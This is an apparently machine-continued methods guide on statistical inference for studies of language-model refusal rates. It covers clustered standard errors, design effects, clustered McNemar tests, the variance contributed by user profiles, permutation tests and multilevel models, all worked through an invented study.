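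Hazard categories are harder to classify because their role depends on the claim. If a study tests eight categories and makes claims about only those eight, the categories are a fixed part of the design and the request remains the unit. If the eight categories stand in for harmful requests in general, the category is the unit, and the study has eight independent observations. Some designs also combine every template with every topic, so each prompt belongs to two clusters. The methods below correct for only one kind of cluster at a time, and the same limit applies when a study uses many profiles.

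### The design effect

The calculation uses the difference scores of +1, 0 and −1 from the paired analysis. Let σ² be the variance of these scores and r their intraclass correlation, which is the correlation between the scores of two prompts in the same cluster. The covariance of those two scores is then rσ².

The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. A cluster of m prompts has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so the variance of its total is

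mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)r)

A study with n prompts has n/m clusters. They are independent, so their variances add up to nσ² × (1 + (m − 1)r). Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average difference:

variance = (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

Without clusters, the variance would be σ²/n. Clustering multiplies it by 1 + (m − 1)r, which is called the design effect. The design effect is 1 when r is 0 and m when r is 1, because at r = 1 extra wordings add no information.

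With four wordings per request and r = 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2. The standard error grows by a factor of √2.2, from 1.9 to 2.8 points. The next table shows the same four-point difference under other values of r. The second column is 400 divided by the design effect, which is the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative.

| r | Equivalent independent prompts | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) | p-value |
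|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 7.6 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 308 | 2.1 | −0.2 to 8.2 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 250 | 2.4 | −0.6 to 8.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 182 | 2.8 | −1.4 to 9.4 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 100 | 3.7 | −3.3 to 11.3 | 0.28 |

The result stops being significant once r exceeds about 0.07, so even a weak resemblance between wordings matters here. Ignoring clusters also raises the false positive rate: if r is 0.4 and the profile has no effect, a test with the uncorrected standard error gives a significant result about 19% of the time instead of 5%.

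Adding more wordings of each request reduces the standard error only to a limit, and only adding requests can lower it further. As the number of wordings per request, m, grows, the variance approaches rσ² divided by the number of requests. For 100 requests with r = 0.4 and σ² = 0.138, the standard error cannot fall below about 2.35 points, however many wordings the researchers add or responses they collect. Even at that limit, a four-point difference would have a p-value of about 0.09.

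### Why r must describe the differences

The formula needs the correlation between difference scores within a request, which is easy to confuse with the correlation between refusals. Refusals are usually strongly correlated within a request, since a model that refuses one wording of a request for bomb instructions will tend to refuse the others. But if it refuses all four wordings under both conditions, their difference scores are all 0, and the request provides no evidence about whether the profile's effect is shared between wordings.

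Let u be a prompt's refusal score without the profile and v its score with it. For two wordings i and j of one request, the covariance of the differences is

Cov(vᵢ, vⱼ) + Cov(uᵢ, uⱼ) − Cov(vᵢ, uⱼ) − Cov(uᵢ, vⱼ)

If some requests are more refusal-prone than others but the profile affects them all equally, the four terms are about the same size and cancel. For example, suppose refusals in the invented study have an intraclass correlation of 0.6 under each condition. The first two terms are then about 0.135 and 0.126. If the last two are 0.130 each, the differences have an r of zero and need no correction. If the last two are 0.103 each, r is 0.4. A researcher can't choose the correction from the figure of 0.6, because it is the same in both cases.

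The mistake can also go the other way. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) simulated about 100,000 people in 100 clusters and gave a random half of them a treatment. The treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half of the clusters and lowered it by 1 in the others. After the regression accounted for the average effect, the remaining variation had a within-cluster correlation of only 0.001, which would suggest that clustering hardly matters. But the clustered standard error was 0.100 and the ordinary one 0.004, because the treatment effect varied so much between clusters. A profile could have a similar effect if it made the model more willing to discuss some requests and less willing to discuss others.

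Randomness in the responses limits how high r can be, because the model generates each response separately. In the earlier illustration, random responses accounted for 0.10 of the total variance of 0.138, so r could not have exceeded 0.28. An r of 0.4 therefore implies a more consistent model than the one in that illustration. Averaging several responses to each prompt reduces the randomness, which lowers the total variance and raises r. A pilot study with one response per prompt will therefore give an r that is too low for a main study with ten.

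### The clustered standard error, term by term

Researchers can correct the standard error without estimating r. Miller gives this formula for paired differences:

SE = (1/n) √( Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j (d_ic − d̄)(d_jc − d̄) )

Here d_ic is the difference score of prompt i in cluster c, d̄ is the average difference over all prompts, and n is the number of prompts. The outer sum runs over clusters, and the two inner sums run over every pair of prompts within a cluster, including each prompt paired with itself. These self-pairs contribute squared deviations from the average, which alone would give the ordinary paired standard error. Two different prompts contribute a positive amount if they deviate in the same direction and a negative amount if they deviate in opposite directions. Prompts in different clusters are not paired because the formula assumes that clusters are independent.

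The double sum within a cluster equals the square of the cluster's total deviation, so the researcher can add up the deviations within each request, square each total, add the squares, take the square root and divide by n.

Suppose the average difference is 0.04 and one request has the scores +1, +1, 0 and 0. Its deviations from the average are 0.96, 0.96, −0.04 and −0.04, which add up to 1.84. Squaring this total gives 3.39, while squaring each deviation separately and adding the squares gives 1.85. For a request with the scores +1, −1, 0 and 0, the deviations add up to −0.16, and the same two calculations give 0.03 and 2.01. Clustering thus raises the standard error when wordings of a request change together and lowers it when they change in opposite directions.

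The 56 discordant pairs in the invented study could be spread over the 100 requests like this, with no request changing in both directions:

| Refusals gained or lost with the profile, out of 4 wordings | Number of requests | Contribution to the sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| +4 | 3 | 44.2 |
| +3 | 2 | 16.1 |
| +2 | 4 | 13.5 |
| +1 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 0 | 67 | 1.7 |
| −1 | 8 | 10.8 |
| −2 | 6 | 28.0 |

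The contributions add up to 121.4, so the standard error is √121.4/400, or 2.8 points. Without clustering, the sum would be 55.4. The ratio of the two sums is 2.2, the design effect for r = 0.4. More than a third of the 121.4 comes from the three requests whose wordings all switched from answers to refusals.

### How much clustering has mattered in practice

In 2024, Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic's models on three capability tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same math problems in ten languages.

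| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Squaring the ratios gives design effects of about 9.3, 3.5 and 1.2. If all the clusters in a test were the same size, these would correspond to intraclass correlations of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. DROP has the largest ratio partly because it has the largest clusters, with about 16 questions per passage.

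MGSM is the closest of the three to a refusal test with paraphrases, since a translation is a kind of rewording. But all three ratios describe a single model's score. The ratio for a difference between two conditions could be much smaller if the shared difficulty of a problem cancels, or larger if the effect varies from problem to problem. The ratios are a good reason to check for clustering in a refusal study, but not a reliable estimate of how large the correction will be.

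### The cluster bootstrap

To handle clusters, the bootstrap resamples whole requests instead of individual prompts. In the invented study, a computer draws 100 requests at random from the original 100, with replacement, so some requests appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn request keeps all four of its wordings and their results under both conditions. The computer calculates the difference in refusal rates and repeats the procedure several thousand times. The standard deviation of these differences is the standard error, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95% interval.

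Resampling individual prompts instead of whole requests would break up the clusters and bring back the standard error of 1.9 points. When all clusters are the same size, as here, the cluster bootstrap gives the same standard error as the formula, apart from random variation in the resampling. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. Bootstrapping is useful, for example, for the ratio of two refusal rates, because the formula above does not apply to it directly.

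### Clustered versions of McNemar's test

Medical statisticians met the same problem in studies that take several paired measurements from each patient. Eliasziw and Donner (1991) adjusted McNemar's test by a factor based on an intraclass correlation, and proposed two ways to estimate that correlation. *A robust adjustment to McNemar test when the data are clustered* (Wu, 2021) reports that researchers cannot calculate the first estimate when there are few discordant pairs, and that the second can be wrong even in large samples if the data do not follow a particular distribution.

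Later tests by Obuchowski (1998) and by Durkalski and colleagues (2003) avoid estimating a correlation. Let T be a cluster's net change, the sum of its difference scores. For K clusters, Obuchowski's statistic simplifies to

χ² = ((K − 1)/K) × (ΣT)² / ΣT²

Durkalski's statistic divides each cluster's net change by its number of prompts, m:

χ² = (ΣT/m)² / Σ(T/m)²

Durkalski's and Obuchowski's statistics both use the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, as McNemar's test does. If every cluster contains a single prompt, the net change T is +1 or −1 for each discordant pair and 0 for the rest, so Durkalski's statistic becomes McNemar's (c − b)²/(b + c). In the invented study, the net changes add up to 16 and their squares add up to 124, so Durkalski's statistic is 16²/124 = 2.06. Obuchowski's is 2.04. Both p-values are about 0.15, compared with 0.03 for the ordinary McNemar's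 test.

Obuchowski's and Durkalski's tests differ more when clusters have different sizes. McCarthy (2007), in *Adjustment to the McNemar's Test for the Analysis of Clustered Matched-Pair Data*, applied both to two kinds of scan of 51 glands in 21 patients. The scans disagreed on eight glands, seven in one direction and one in the other. The p-value was 0.034 on McNemar's test, 0.090 on Obuchowski's and 0.128 on Durkalski's. Durkalski's test weights patients equally, while Obuchowski's weights glands equally. Obuchowski's null hypothesis is that the two overall rates are equal, and Durkalski's is that they are equal within every cluster.

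In refusal studies, Obuchowski's test suits a difference in refusal rates calculated over all prompts. Durkalski's is more suitable if the researchers want every request to count equally, however many wordings it has. A package for the statistical language R, available on CRAN, includes all three adjusted tests. According to its documentation, the ordinary McNemar's test is unsuitable for clustered data.

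### Few clusters

All these methods need many clusters, even when there are many prompts. In the extreme case where all the prompts belong to one cluster, their deviations from the average add up to zero, so the formula for the clustered standard error gives zero. With a handful of clusters, the standard error still tends to be too small. A researcher who clusters 400 prompts by eight hazard categories will run into this problem.

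A simple remedy is to multiply the variance by K/(K − 1), the factor in Obuchowski's test, and replace 1.96 with the corresponding value from a t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the bell curve. These changes widen the 95% interval by only 2% with 100 clusters, but by 29% with eight and 58% with five.

The clustered McNemar tests have a similar weakness. Durkalski's statistic cannot exceed the number of clusters that show a net change. Melnikova, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, used the test to compare the answers of 33 cancer patients with those of a relative, treating each patient-relative pair as a cluster of 7 to 24 questions per topic. Some subgroups, such as siblings, contained only five clusters. If all five shifted in the same direction by the same amount, the statistic would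 be 5, and the chi-square distribution would give a p-value of 0.025. But if each cluster were independently and equally likely to shift either way, all five would shift in the same direction with a probability of 2/32, or 0.0625, so the chi-square p-value overstates the evidence.

A sign-flip test avoids that approximation. If the profile has no effect on any request, the labels "with profile" and "without profile" are interchangeable, and swapping them for a whole request reverses the sign of its net change. The test reverses the signs of the net changes for randomly chosen requests, repeats this thousands of times, and counts how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed 16. In the invented study, this gives a p-value of about 0.18. The test works with any number of clusters, but it cannot produce a significant result unless at least six show a net change. Economists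 often use a related method, the wild cluster bootstrap, which reverses the signs of regression errors cluster by cluster.

Bowyer and colleagues repeated their simulation with clustered questions instead of independent ones. In small data sets, intervals based on the central limit theorem contained the true accuracy too rarely, even when they accounted for clustering. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each cluster gave intervals that contained the true accuracy as often as they should at every sample size. In that model, the cluster accuracies follow a Beta distribution around the overall accuracy, and the data determine how widely they spread.

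The simulation was a hard test for the clustered standard error, because the intraclass correlation in the data averaged about 0.6. It also favoured the Bayesian model, which had the same structure as the process that generated the data. The simulation covered a single model's accuracy rather than a paired difference, so a refusal study would need to modify the Bayesian method. The result is still a good reason to distrust a clustered standard error from a few dozen prompts.

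### Unequal clusters

Clusters of unequal size make the variance larger than their average size suggests. Repeating the derivation of the design effect with a different size m for each cluster gives

design effect = 1 + (Σm²/n − 1)r

Suppose the 400 prompts consist of 50 requests with one wording each and 50 requests with seven wordings each. The average is still four wordings per request, but Σm²/n is 2,500/400 = 6.25. With r = 0.4, the design effect rises from 2.2 to 3.1 and the standard error from 2.8 to 3.3 points.

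The clustered formula still works when cluster sizes differ moderately, because it uses the actual total for each cluster. It becomes unreliable when one or two clusters contain a large share of the prompts, because the result then depends mainly on those clusters. Researchers can avoid this by averaging the difference scores within each request and analyzing the 100 averages. Each request then has equal weight, whether it has one wording or seven. This also changes what the study estimates, from the average effect over prompts to the average effect over requests, so researchers should choose the weighting before they see the results.

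### When clustering is unnecessary

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022), in the final version of the paper described above, argue that the need for clustering depends on how researchers selected the observations and assigned the treatment, not on whether observations in a group resemble each other. They consider it a mistake to follow the common rule of clustering whenever it makes the standard error larger, which assumes that caution does no harm.

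Selection is clustered if researchers first draw some clusters from a larger population and then take observations from those clusters. The invented study does this, because its 100 requests represent many others that the researchers could have written. If researchers instead draw 400 prompts at random from a log of millions of real user messages, each prompt is an independent draw, even though some will be about the same topic and the model may treat those alike. Clustering the standard errors by topic would then only make the interval too wide.

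Assignment is clustered if whole groups receive the same treatment, as when researchers run all four wordings of some requests with the profile and all four wordings of others without it. They then need to cluster their standard errors by request, even if they drew the prompts at random. A paired study avoids clustered assignment because every prompt appears under both conditions.

The ordinary standard error is correct if neither selection nor assignment is clustered. Abadie and colleagues also show that it is correct when selection is clustered, as long as assignment is not and the treatment has the same effect on everyone. In a paired refusal study, the same effect would mean that the profile raises the probability of refusal by the same amount on every prompt. Few researchers could defend that assumption, since a profile is likely to matter more for some requests than for others.

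The simulation with opposite effects in different clusters shows that unnecessary clustering can make intervals far too wide. The sample included all 100 clusters in the population, so there were no unseen clusters to allow for. Over 10,000 repetitions, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true average effect 95% of the time, while the clustered intervals contained it every time. If the 100 clusters had been a small random sample from a much larger number, the clustered intervals would have been correct. The data would look the same in both cases, so researchers can't use a statistical test to determine whether selection was clustered. They have to know how they chose their prompts and which prompts their claim covers.

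A study may also include a large share of the clusters in the population, but not all of them. For this case Abadie and colleagues take a weighted average of two variances:

variance = q × (variance if the sample includes every cluster) + (1 − q) × (clustered variance)

Here q is the share of the population's clusters that appear in the sample. If a developer's policy lists 12 hazard categories and a study covers nine of them, q is 0.75. The methods can give very different standard errors. In data on the earnings of 2.6 million Americans, grouped by state, the standard error for the effect of attending college was 0.0012 without clustering and 0.0269 with it. Since the data covered every state, q was 1, and the new method gave 0.0035. The method requires many observations under both conditions in every cluster, so it could suit hazard categories with hundreds of prompts each, but not clusters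 that each contain four wordings of one request.

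## When does the choice of user profiles add its own uncertainty?

The invented study tested one profile, which is enough if a team only wants to know whether that exact text makes the model more cautious, perhaps because it is a product's default profile. Teams usually want to make broader claims, for example that a model refuses disabled users more often, or that personalization in general makes it more cautious. Many different texts could describe a disabled user, and some would raise the refusal rate more than others. A broader claim therefore treats the profiles in the study as a sample of the texts the team could have used.

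Suppose the true effects of all these possible profiles have a standard deviation of 4 points. The invented study estimated the effect of its own profile at 4 points, with a standard error of 1.86. As an estimate of the average effect across such profiles, the same figure has a standard error of √(4² + 1.86²) = 4.4 points and a 95% interval from −4.6 to 12.6. More prompts would shrink the 1.86 but not the standard deviation between profiles, which a team can't estimate if it tests only one.

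### From words to profiles

Psychologists who study language faced this problem decades ago. In a typical experiment, participants read two kinds of words, and the researchers average each participant's reading times for each kind and test the difference across participants. This test shows whether the result would hold for other people reading the same words. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark used the term "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" for the habit of extending such results to other words. A factor is fixed if the researchers care only about the levels they tested, and random if those levels represent others. Clark argued that individual words differ in ways that affect the results, just as participants do, so the analysis has to treat both as random.

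Clark proposed combining two tests. Let SE₁ be the standard error of the difference across participants and SE₂ the standard error across words. For two kinds of word, the test statistics are F₁ = difference²/SE₁² and F₂ = difference²/SE₂², and Clark's combined statistic is

min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂) = difference² / (SE₁² + SE₂²)

Forster and Dickinson (1976) simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, F₁ or F₂ alone gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. But min F′ was very conservative when words, or participants' reactions to the two kinds of word, varied little. This is because SE₁ and SE₂ both include the noise in individual responses, so adding their squares counts that noise twice.

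Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, applied the argument to experiments that show participants pictures of people, such as Black and white people in a test of implicit attitudes. Researchers in that field seldom accounted for their choice of pictures. Judd and colleagues proposed a single model with random effects for both participants and pictures. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2016) reviews the possible designs. It cites one research area where studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 targets, the people or things that participants respond to. In a refusal study, prompts take the place of participants and profiles that of targets, and the imbalance is often larger.

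### Are hand-written profiles a sample of anything?

Researchers usually write their user profiles or ask a language model to write them, rather than drawing them at random from a list. One possible objection is that the "population of profiles" is therefore imaginary and a standard error for it is meaningless.

But the same is true of most prompts. A team that treats 400 hand-written prompts as a sample of similar prompts has no good reason to treat five hand-written profiles differently. Leaving out the variation between profiles also requires an assumption, that untested profiles would have the same average effect as the tested ones. As with prompts, the larger standard error that includes this variation is still a minimum, because it doesn't allow for a biased choice of profiles. A team that rejects the imaginary population can limit its claims to the profiles it tested, as Li, Chen and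 Saphra (2024) did in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* with five biographies per identity.

Some profiles are fixed. Messing (2026) in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* treats test items and prompt wordings as random but models as fixed, because researchers usually choose models deliberately and don't want to generalize to others. By that standard, a product's default profile is fixed, while a biography that a team wrote to represent older users is random.

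The rule about clustered selection and assignment gives another reason to cluster by profile. *Clustering with Potential Multidimensionality* (2024) extends the rule to data with two kinds of cluster, and justifies two-way clustering when, for example, researchers sample clusters of one kind and assign the treatment by clusters of the other. When a study compares groups of users, every response under one profile has the same group label, so assignment is clustered by profile. A team that attributes a difference in refusal rates to the group therefore needs to cluster by profile, even if it doesn't want to generalize beyond the profiles it tested.

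Simonsohn (2025) objects for a different reason in *Stimulus Plots*, saying that methodologists have misunderstood what stimuli are for. With Montealegre and Evangelidis, Simonsohn argues that researchers should choose stimuli to check that an effect has the cause they claim, not to represent all the stimuli they left out. Five to ten well-chosen stimuli can then be enough, and researchers should look at the result for each one as well as the average. One example is a study of whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret misdeed when the misdeed was intentional. The average over 20 stories showed a clear effect, but nearly half of the stories showed none. The largest effect came from a story about self-harm, where readers may have wanted to help the person rather than punish him. In another study, participants chose Black partners equally often on average in expansive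 and constricted poses (about 22% of the time), but they chose one of these partners 13% of the time in the expansive pose and 47% in the constricted pose.

Researchers should publish the refusal rate for every profile. If a profile of a disabled user also mentions strong painkillers, it may raise refusals of questions about drugs for reasons that have little to do with disability. Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, similarly warn that relying on too few stimuli can leave it unclear what an experiment has manipulated. Publishing these rates does not make the average more precise, however. Results from five profiles can reveal a confound like the painkillers and still leave the average effect for disabled users uncertain by several percentage points.

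### The variance when every profile meets every prompt

In a crossed design, the team sends every prompt with every profile. Ten profiles and 400 prompts make 4,000 combinations, and the team also sends the 400 prompts without a profile. The average profile effect is the refusal rate over the 4,000 combinations minus the rate without a profile.

Let J be the number of profiles and n the number of prompts. The model gives K responses to each prompt with each profile and K₀ responses to each prompt without one. As before, σ₁² and σ₂² are the response variances without and with a profile. Three more variances describe how the true effect varies:

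- τ² is the variance between profiles in their average effect.
- β² is the variance between prompts in how much profiles affect them on average.
- γ² is the interaction, the variation specific to a combination of profile and prompt. For example, a chemistry degree may matter only for questions about explosives.

Each of these variances shrinks in proportion to the number of independent draws that the study makes from it:

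variance = τ²/J + β²/n + γ²/(nJ) + σ₂²/(nJK) + σ₁²/(nK₀)

The last term comes from the no-profile responses, which serve as the baseline for every profile. If the model happens to refuse unusually often without a profile, the estimated effect of every profile is too low. Adding profiles doesn't reduce this noise, because they all share the same baseline.

In the earlier illustration, the response variance was 0.05 in each condition, and the profile's true effect had a variance of 0.038 across prompts. The next table splits the 0.038 into 0.018 for β² and 0.020 for γ², sets τ to 4 points, and uses 400 prompts with K = 1. Variances in the table are in squared percentage points.

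| Source | 1 profile | 10 profiles | 100 profiles | 10 profiles, 10 no-profile responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles | 16 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| Prompts | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Responses with a profile | 1.25 | 0.125 | 0.0125 | 0.125 |
| Responses without a profile | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.125 |
| **Total** | 19.45 | 3.48 | 1.88 | 2.35 |
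| **Standard error (points)** | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Even with unlimited profiles, the standard error would be 1.3 points, mostly because of the baseline (the responses without a profile). With ten profiles, adding nine baseline responses per prompt, or 3,600 in total, would reduce the standard error from 1.86 to 1.53 points. Using the same number of responses to add nine profiles would reduce it only to 1.62.

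The shared baseline also means that dividing the standard deviation of the ten profile effects by √10 understates the standard error of their average. In this example, it would give about 1.3 points instead of 1.9, because an error in the baseline moves all ten effects together and leaves their spread unchanged. The calculation misses the variation between prompts for the same reason.

If the 400 prompts are wordings of 100 requests, the terms that involve prompts also need the correction for clustering.

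The size of each variance has to be measured. In a study of how language models judge the safety of responses, Messing found that prompt wording contributed less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of judging models contributed 44%. The spread between profiles could also be small, but a team has to test several profiles to find out.

### Two groups with five profiles each

Suppose a team writes five profiles of disabled users and five of other users and sends the same prompts with all ten. The noise of the no-profile arm cancels when the team subtracts one group's effect from the other's, so this comparison doesn't need that arm at all. With J profiles in each group, the variance of the difference is

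variance = 2τ²/J + ν²/n + 2(γ² + σ₂²/K)/(nJ)

Here ν² is the variance between prompts in the true difference between the groups. Judd and colleagues give an equivalent formula. As the number of prompts grows, only the first term remains. If the profiles within each group have a standard deviation of 4 points, that term is 2 × 16/5 = 6.4, so the standard error can't fall below √6.4, or about 2.5 points.

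The 95% interval extends more than 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed difference, because the team has to estimate the spread between profiles from only ten of them. An observed spread of 4 points would be compatible with a true spread from 2.7 to 7.7. The t distribution with eight degrees of freedom allows for this by replacing 1.96 with 2.31. With a standard error of 2.53, the interval therefore extends about 5.8 points either way. An observed difference of five points between the groups would not be significant, however many prompts the team had used.

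With ν² set to 0.01 and the other values as before, the standard error is 3.2 points for 100 prompts, 2.7 for 400 and 2.55 for 4,000. Going from 400 to 4,000 prompts requires 36,000 more responses and reduces the standard error by less than 0.2 points.

Leaving out the profile term, by contrast, makes the standard error look like 1.0 point for 400 prompts. If the two kinds of user have the same average refusal rate, a test with that standard error gives a false positive about 48% of the time. With 4,000 prompts, the apparent standard error falls to 0.3 points and the false positive rate rises to 81%. In Messing's simulations, too, intervals that leave out such variation contain the true value less often as the number of test items grows.

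A team can reduce this uncertainty without collecting more responses by writing each biography in two versions that differ only in the words that reveal the group. This follows the advice of Judd and colleagues to cross a random factor with the condition whenever possible. The effects of each biography's other details then cancel, as the effects of each prompt do in a paired test. If the effect of the changed words has a standard deviation of only 1 point between biographies, five biographies give a minimum standard error of 1/√5 = 0.45 points and an interval of about 1.2 points either way. Matching also removes the bias that arises when one group's profiles are longer or mention different jobs. But it narrows the question, because the real profiles of two groups may differ in much more than a few words.

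Another option is to use new profiles for every prompt. Judd and colleagues show that giving each participant different targets always provides more statistical power than giving everyone the same ones, if the number of responses stays the same. If each of 400 prompts had five new profiles per group, the 4,000 responses would involve 4,000 profiles, and the standard error would fall from 2.7 points to about 1.0. Language models can write profiles cheaply, but texts generated from one template may be too similar to count as independent. The team also couldn't check each profile's results as Simonsohn recommends, because each profile would have only one response.

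### Two-way clustered standard errors

The clustered standard error for related prompts allowed for one kind of cluster. In a crossed design, each response belongs to two, its profile and its prompt. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering*, extended the method to such data. (This is the economist Douglas Miller, not the Miller who wrote about error bars for evaluations.) The two-way formula adds up the products of deviations for all pairs of responses that share a profile, a prompt or both. Standard software can calculate it in three steps:

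variance = V(profile) + V(prompt) − V(profile and prompt)

The first two terms are ordinary clustered variances. Each includes the pairs that share both a profile and a prompt, so the third term subtracts those pairs once. For the two groups with 400 prompts, if the method worked perfectly, the variance would be about 7.10 + 0.95 − 0.70 = 7.35, which gives the same standard error of 2.7 points as before.

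With this method, the researcher doesn't need to estimate τ² or the other variances. But it assumes many clusters of both kinds, and five or ten profiles are too few. With five profiles per group, the first term is a fifth too small, because profile rates lie closer to their own group's average than to the true average. The usual correction for ten clusters multiplies this term by 10/9, which still leaves it 11% too small. With many prompts, using the corrected standard error with the usual 1.96 cutoff gives false positives about 10% of the time instead of 5%.

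MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2024), in *Jackknife Inference with Two-Way Clustering*, report that two-way tests often perform poorly in samples of realistic size. Their earlier paper, *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022), warns that results can be "seriously unreliable" when there are few clusters of either kind or their sizes are very unequal. Because the two-way formula subtracts a term, the estimated variance can even be negative. Cameron and colleagues found that this is rare and happens mostly in data with very few clusters and no real need for two-way clustering.

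MacKinnon and colleagues recommend calculating the standard error three ways (clustered by profile, by prompt and by both) and using the largest. They take the critical value from a t distribution whose degrees of freedom are one less than the smaller number of clusters, which is nine for ten profiles. They also replace each variance with a jackknife estimate, which leaves out one cluster at a time and measures how much the result changes. In the example with five profiles per group, the jackknife makes the profile term about 12% too large instead of 11% too small, which is the more cautious error. In their simulations, these changes often made the tests surprisingly accurate. They are less satisfied with the wild cluster bootstrap, because no existing version can reproduce both kinds of correlation.

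### Permuting the labels of whole profiles

With so few profiles, a permutation test is simpler. If the group makes no difference to refusals, the labels "disabled" and "not disabled" are interchangeable, so every division of the ten profiles into two sets of five is equally likely. The researcher calculates each profile's refusal rate over all the prompts, then finds the difference between the two sets' average rates for every possible division. The p-value is the share of divisions with a difference at least as large as the observed one.

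Suppose the refusal rates over 400 prompts are these:

| Group | Refusal rates of the five profiles | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled users | 31%, 34%, 36%, 39%, 42% | 36.4% |
| Other users | 27%, 30%, 33%, 35%, 37% | 32.4% |

Ten profiles can be divided into two labelled sets of five in 252 ways. In 46 of them, the averages differ by at least four points in either direction, so the p-value is 46/252, or 0.18. A t-test on the ten rates gives 0.16. Pooling the 2,000 responses in each group and comparing the two rates as independent groups would give 0.008.

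The researcher must permute whole profiles, as the cluster bootstrap resamples whole requests. The smallest possible p-value depends on the number of profiles. It is 2/252, or 0.008, with five per group and 2/70, or 0.03, with four. With three per group it is 2/20, or 0.10, so a study that small cannot produce a significant result. If the biographies come in matched pairs, the researcher swaps labels only within pairs, as in the sign-flip test for requests, and needs at least six pairs to reach significance.

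The permutation test doesn't assume a particular distribution of profile effects, but it treats the prompts as fixed. This matters little with 400 prompts, where variation between prompts contributed only 0.25 out of a total variance of 7.35, but it could matter with 20. The test also assumes that the two sets of profiles are comparable apart from the group. If the team wrote longer or more personal texts for disabled users, a small p-value could reflect those differences in the writing rather than the users' disability.

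## What does a multilevel model estimate that simpler tests do not?

Clustered standard errors and permutation tests describe an average difference and its uncertainty. A multilevel model, also called a mixed or hierarchical model, estimates how much that difference varies between requests and between profiles as well. Suppose the effects of different profiles follow a bell curve with an average of 4 points and a standard deviation of 4. About 16% of profiles would then lower the refusal rate, although the average profile raises it. The model can also estimate each profile's effect and handle data in which some profiles have many more responses than others, but it requires more assumptions than the simpler methods.

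### Building the model

A refusal rate cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so a model that adds effects on the rate itself could predict impossible rates. A logistic model avoids this by adding effects on the log-odds. If p is the refusal rate, the odds of refusal are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The log-odds are 0 at a refusal rate of 50%, negative below it and positive above it.

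For the invented study, the simplest logistic model is

log-odds of refusal = β₀ + β₁x

where x is 0 without the profile and 1 with it. The intercept β₀ is ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.85. The condition effect β₁ is ln(0.34/0.66) − ln(0.30/0.70) = 0.18. Raising e to the power of 0.18 gives an odds ratio of 1.20, which means that the odds of refusal are 20% higher with the profile. This model only restates the two rates, and its ordinary standard error treats all 800 responses as independent.

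A random intercept for requests adds a number R₀ to the log-odds of refusal for every response to a given request. R₀ is positive for requests that the language model refuses more often than usual and negative for the others. The researcher assumes that these numbers come from a normal distribution with mean zero and estimates its standard deviation from the data.

Suppose the team tests ten biographies, each in two versions, one of which mentions a disability. Let x be 1 for that version and 0 for the other. Each biography also gets a random intercept, P₀, because some biographies may lead to more refusals in both versions.

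A model with only random intercepts assumes that mentioning the disability shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every request and every biography. Random slopes remove that assumption:

log-odds of refusal = β₀ + β₁x + (R₀ + R₁x) + (P₀ + P₁x)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β₀ | Log-odds of refusal for a typical request and biography, without the disability |
| β₁ | Shift in the log-odds when a typical biography mentions the disability |
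| R₀ | How much more or less often the model refuses this request than a typical one |
| R₁ | How much more or less the disability matters for this request |
| P₀ | How much more or less often the model refuses requests with this biography |
| P₁ | How much more or less the disability matters in this biography |

In the R package lme4, the formula for this model is `refused ~ disability + (1 + disability | request) + (1 + disability | biography)`. If each request has several wordings, the model needs terms for the wordings too. If the comparison condition has no profile, P₀ drops out and P₁ describes how the profiles' effects differ.

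### What goes wrong without random slopes

If the true effect varies, a model without random slopes understates the standard error, just as a test that ignores clusters does.

*Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) uses simulated experiments to argue that researchers should include every random effect the design justifies. For a paired refusal study, this means a random slope for each group that appears under both conditions and represents a larger population.

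Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, then measured how much an omitted slope matters when researchers ask whether an effect differs between two groups. Each simulated data set had 24 participants, and no such difference existed. The analogous refusal study would have 24 requests, half about drugs and half about weapons, and would ask whether a profile matters more for one topic. Barr varied the number of observations of each participant in each condition and found these false positive rates at an intended 5%:

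| Observations per condition | Random intercepts only | Random intercepts and slopes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 6% |
| 8 | 27% | 6% |
| 16 | 40% | 6% |

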